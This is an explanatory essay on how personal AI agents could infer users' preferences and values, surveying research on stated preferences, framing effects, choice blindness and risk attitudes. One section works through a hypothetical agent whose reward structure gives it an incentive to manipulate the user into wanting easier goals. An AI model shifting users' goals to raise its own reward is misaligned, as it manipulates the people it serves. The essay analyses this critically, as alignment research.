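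Relying on stated preferences, the ones the user reports, allows people to disown a habit. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) sums up this policy as "do as I say, not as I do". An agent that followed it would discourage the curry. But the user also said "order the usual curry", so the agent has to decide whether Sunday's general statement outranks Thursday's specific one, and neither statement settles that. People also tend to give answers that make them look good, though perhaps less so when talking to software.

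A third possibility is what the user would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. This works best for a user who has never added up the bills. If the £260 would shock them, an agent that silently orders the curry is helping them make a mistake. But nobody can observe what the user would say after such reflection, so the agent has to guess, and its designer's opinions may influence the guess. Clatterbuck and her co-authors consider these "deep" preferences the hardest to elicit. They set such preferences aside because a developer who wanted to follow them would have to impose rules that no user had supplied.

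Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an agent should follow standards suited to its role. They suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants, recognises that some choices are hard, and respects the values behind a request. It also lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. On Thursday, such an agent might mention the month's total, offer a cheaper dinner, and order the curry if the user still wants it. Unlike the other approaches, this one tells the agent what to do when the user's words and choices conflict. However, someone has to write the standards, and the paper's proposal that everyone with a stake negotiate them hasn't been carried out. The agent must also still learn about the individual, since one user would welcome the reminder and another would hate it.

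*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes fixing part of the standard in advance. AI systems would aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would adapt to people only where people can legitimately differ. An agent that kept to this minimum couldn't lie about the bill. It would still need another way to decide about the curry, because people can legitimately differ on how to weigh dinner against savings.

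### Why a preference isn't a value

Developers commonly train AI systems on people's preferences and treat the result as alignment with those people's values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory in economics.

The objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* starts from the point that a preference ranks options without giving reasons. A user who prefers ordering curry to cooking may be tired, may have a partner who loves the restaurant, or may want to support its owner. All three reasons lead to the same order on Thursday, but they lead to different dinners when the user has a day off, eats alone, or learns that the restaurant has been sold. An agent that stores only the ranking has no basis for extending it to these cases.

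Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates each option by several values, such as cost, health and company, then weighs these against one another as far as they can, and acts on the result. A reward function records the result of the weighing but not the reasons for it. The weighing can also change with context. Someone who compares the price of every tin of tomatoes may spend freely on a funeral. And if the person can't weigh two values against each other, there is no complete ranking to record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful evidence for an agent but shouldn't be its target.

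A designer could make the values themselves the inputs to the reward function, with a weight on each. This would help the agent deal with new options, but it would still assume that a large enough gain in any value can make up for a loss in any other.

The case for following preferences is strongest for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Much of what personal agents do is similar. An agent also can't observe anyone's reasons directly, so it has to learn about them from choices and answers anyway. Finally, following preferences leaves the decision with the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which welfare economists defend judging people's welfare by their own choices, mainly because the alternative seems paternalistic. An agent that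 refuses to order the curry to save money may be right about the user's values, but it has still made a decision that belonged to the user.

Preferences are a good working guide when the user can easily compare the options and a mistake would do little harm. They are a poor guide for a request like "help me save money", which covers months of different decisions and requires the agent to resist some of the user's own choices.

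### Answers that depend on the question

Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, so a user's answer to an agent may not reflect a preference they already had. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the figures were equivalent.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this in the kind of ratings that developers use to train language models. In one dataset, 100 people had rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful requests to an AI system were. The researchers picked three pairs of requests that they judged to have the same meaning in different words, which gave 281 comparisons.

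| Difference between one person's two ratings | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 70.8% |
| 16 to 30 points | 12.5% |
| More than 30 points | 16.7% |

One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In a second dataset, someone rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues think this person had no opinion to report, which is plausible for a rating of a greeting.

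Three pairs of requests are a small sample, and people probably think harder about their own savings than about a stranger's chatbot. Most of the ratings were fairly stable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preferences are genuine. To recognise these, they suggest checking whether a preference stays the same over time and across wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related attitudes.

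People may also fail to notice when someone changes their answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to read pairs of AI replies and pick the better one. Four times per person, Wu then presented the rejected reply as the one they had picked and asked them to justify their choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

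The participants had no stake in the replies and couldn't see the two side by side. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, so some may have noticed and not bothered to object. Even so, the result is a problem for agents that check their estimates by reading them back. If an agent has recorded the wrong answer and asks, "You told me that saving matters more to you than eating well. Is that correct?", the person might agree anyway, so a yes is weaker evidence than it appears.

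### When the agent changes what the user wants

A question can change later preferences as well as the immediate answer. Wu cites experiments in which people chose between two faces, accepted the other face as their choice, and carried the false preference into later choices. In others, secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that choosing something can make people value it more, especially when their original preference was weak. An agent that asks "Shall I order the usual?" every Thursday at seven may therefore strengthen the habit it is trying to learn about. Asking on Sunday what the user plans to cook might strengthen the plan instead. No time of asking is neutral, because hunger and tiredness also change what people want.

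An agent could also profit from changing the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an agent whose reward depends on the user's current goal, or context, $c_t$, and which maximises the total over time:

$$U = \sum_t R(s_t, c_t)$$

Suppose the agent earns up to 10 points a week for serving the user's current goal. It averages 5 points while the user wants to save money, because saving is hard. It would average 10 if the user wanted only good takeaways, because ordering them is easy. Over a year, the agent would earn 260 points by helping the user save and almost 520 by persuading them in the first week to want only takeaways. It therefore has an incentive to change the user's goal, even if nobody designed it to manipulate people.

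Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on work by Thornley to suggest that the agent should not rank futures in which the user's goals differ. It would still try to do well at whatever the user wanted, but would have no reason to prefer a year of takeaways to a year of saving. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. The approach also would not reduce the accidental influence of the Thursday question.

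Kanwal and Tran want designers to manage this influence directly. They think an agent should keep the development of a person's preferences coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. These aims are sensible, but someone has to judge which changes are good. A user who stops saving after a parent falls ill may have learned something, changed their values, or given in to stress. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an agent can handle learning by asking what the person would want if better informed, but that this doesn't help when the values themselves change. If the agent serves only the user's current preferences, it may benefit from shifting them. If it averages the user's past, present and future preferences, it needs weights that nobody knows how to set.

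### Copying the user's attitude to risk

Attitudes to risk show how these disagreements affect the design of an agent. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. They have a 50% chance of getting into the fashionable one, which takes no reservations, and are certain to get into the mediocre one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate chooses the mediocre restaurant.

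Suppose the fashionable restaurant is worth 10 points to each of them, the mediocre one 4, and going without dinner 0. Taking the chance is worth 5 points on average, so an agent that maximised the expected score would send both to the fashionable restaurant. Kate would object, even though the agent had her tastes and the odds exactly right.

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and copies their attitude to risk, so it would queue for Nate and book for Kate. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits the attitude to risk, and users choose among a few versions, much as savers choose a cautious or an adventurous pension fund. The proxy makes more sense if people care about how an agent takes risks for them, and the tool if they care only about the results.

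The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that when the user's attitude to risk is unclear, the proxy should assume the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them with broken seatbelts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Under this rule, the proxy books the mediocre restaurant for anyone it doesn't know. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Nate then misses a chance he would have wanted and loses a point per evening on average. Treating that loss as less serious than a lost dinner already assumes an aversion to risk.

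A tool can work without knowing the user's attitude to risk by following a fixed limit, such as "never leave the user without a table". But that limit reflects the developer's attitude to risk, and Nate has to accept it unless he can choose another version.

Asking people detailed questions about risk is a poor way for an agent to learn their attitude to it. In a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury, people were more cautious when gambling for real money than they had been in hypothetical choices. In a later review, Holt and Laury found that which people appeared most cautious depended on the method used. A simple, direct question seems to work better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, people's own rating of their general willingness to take risks predicted their behaviour fairly well.

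Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into a few broad classes and adjusting separately for each kind of task, since someone who leaves little time to catch a flight may be careful with a pension. They lean towards the tool, partly because it lets developers rule out reckless settings. OpenAI, which develops such agents, funded the work. For restaurants, a tool with two or three clearly labelled versions would probably suit both Nate and Kate. A tool is less suitable when the agent writes to people in its user's name, because they will take its boldness or caution for the user's own.

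### Missing facts and unsettled values

When two methods give different estimates of how cautious someone is, one may be inaccurate, or the person may have no single attitude to measure. An agent learning someone's values needs to distinguish the same two possibilities. It can ask the user how many people are coming to dinner, because that question has a true answer. But if the user hasn't decided how much one thing matters compared with another, there may be no answer yet.

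Suppose the user has saved £2,000 and could put it towards a house or spend it on a trip with an elderly parent. They know the costs and dates, and prefer neither. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the small improvement test for such cases. If the two options were exactly equal, taking £50 off the price of the trip would make it better than the house. If the user still has no preference, the options aren't equal, yet neither is better, and philosophers call them incommensurable. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and either two numbers are equal or one is higher.

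The test doesn't separate unsettled values from missing facts, because a user who didn't know how ill the parent was wouldn't be swayed by £50 either. The agent should therefore help the user find the missing facts first, and suspect unsettled values only if the hesitation remains. Some philosophers hold that even then one option is better and the person just can't tell which, though Wang describes this as a minority view. Li reports a 2019 study in which about half of the participants chose in ways that don't fit standard models of rational preference. An agent that assumes every user has a complete ranking will probably be wrong about many of them.

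Wang argues that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and that this gives them a new preference. If so, the answer "the trip" is a decision, and the agent would be wrong to treat it as a report of a preference the person already had. The usual way to calculate a question's value makes this mistake because it assumes that one of the agent's estimates is already correct.

A designer can partly fix this by adding "no settled preference" to the list of estimates. Suppose the agent gives this a probability of 0.2, and preferring the house and preferring the trip 0.4 each. Suppose also that people with a settled preference report it nine times out of ten, however the agent words the question, and that people without one pick the option the agent mentions first nine times out of ten. The agent asks once with the house first, then again a week later with the trip first.

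| The user's answers | Prefers the house | Prefers the trip | No settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "House", after one question | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| "House" both times | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "House", then "trip" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Without the extra estimate, the agent would be 90% sure of the house after one answer. If the user then said "trip", it would return to even odds and perhaps ask a third time, even though more questions of this kind would only produce more answers that depend on wording. Two matching answers aren't proof either. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who consistently understands a word differently from the questioner will pass every check of this kind. If the answers differ, the user may also have changed their mind during the week.

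How an agent should handle an unsettled preference depends on the stakes. Wang thinks it is appropriate to pick arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, and an agent could do the same if the user agreed. The choice between the house and the trip is different because the user may care about having made it themselves. Here the agent can find a refundable fare, work out how many months the trip would add to saving for the house, and tell the user when the fare expires.
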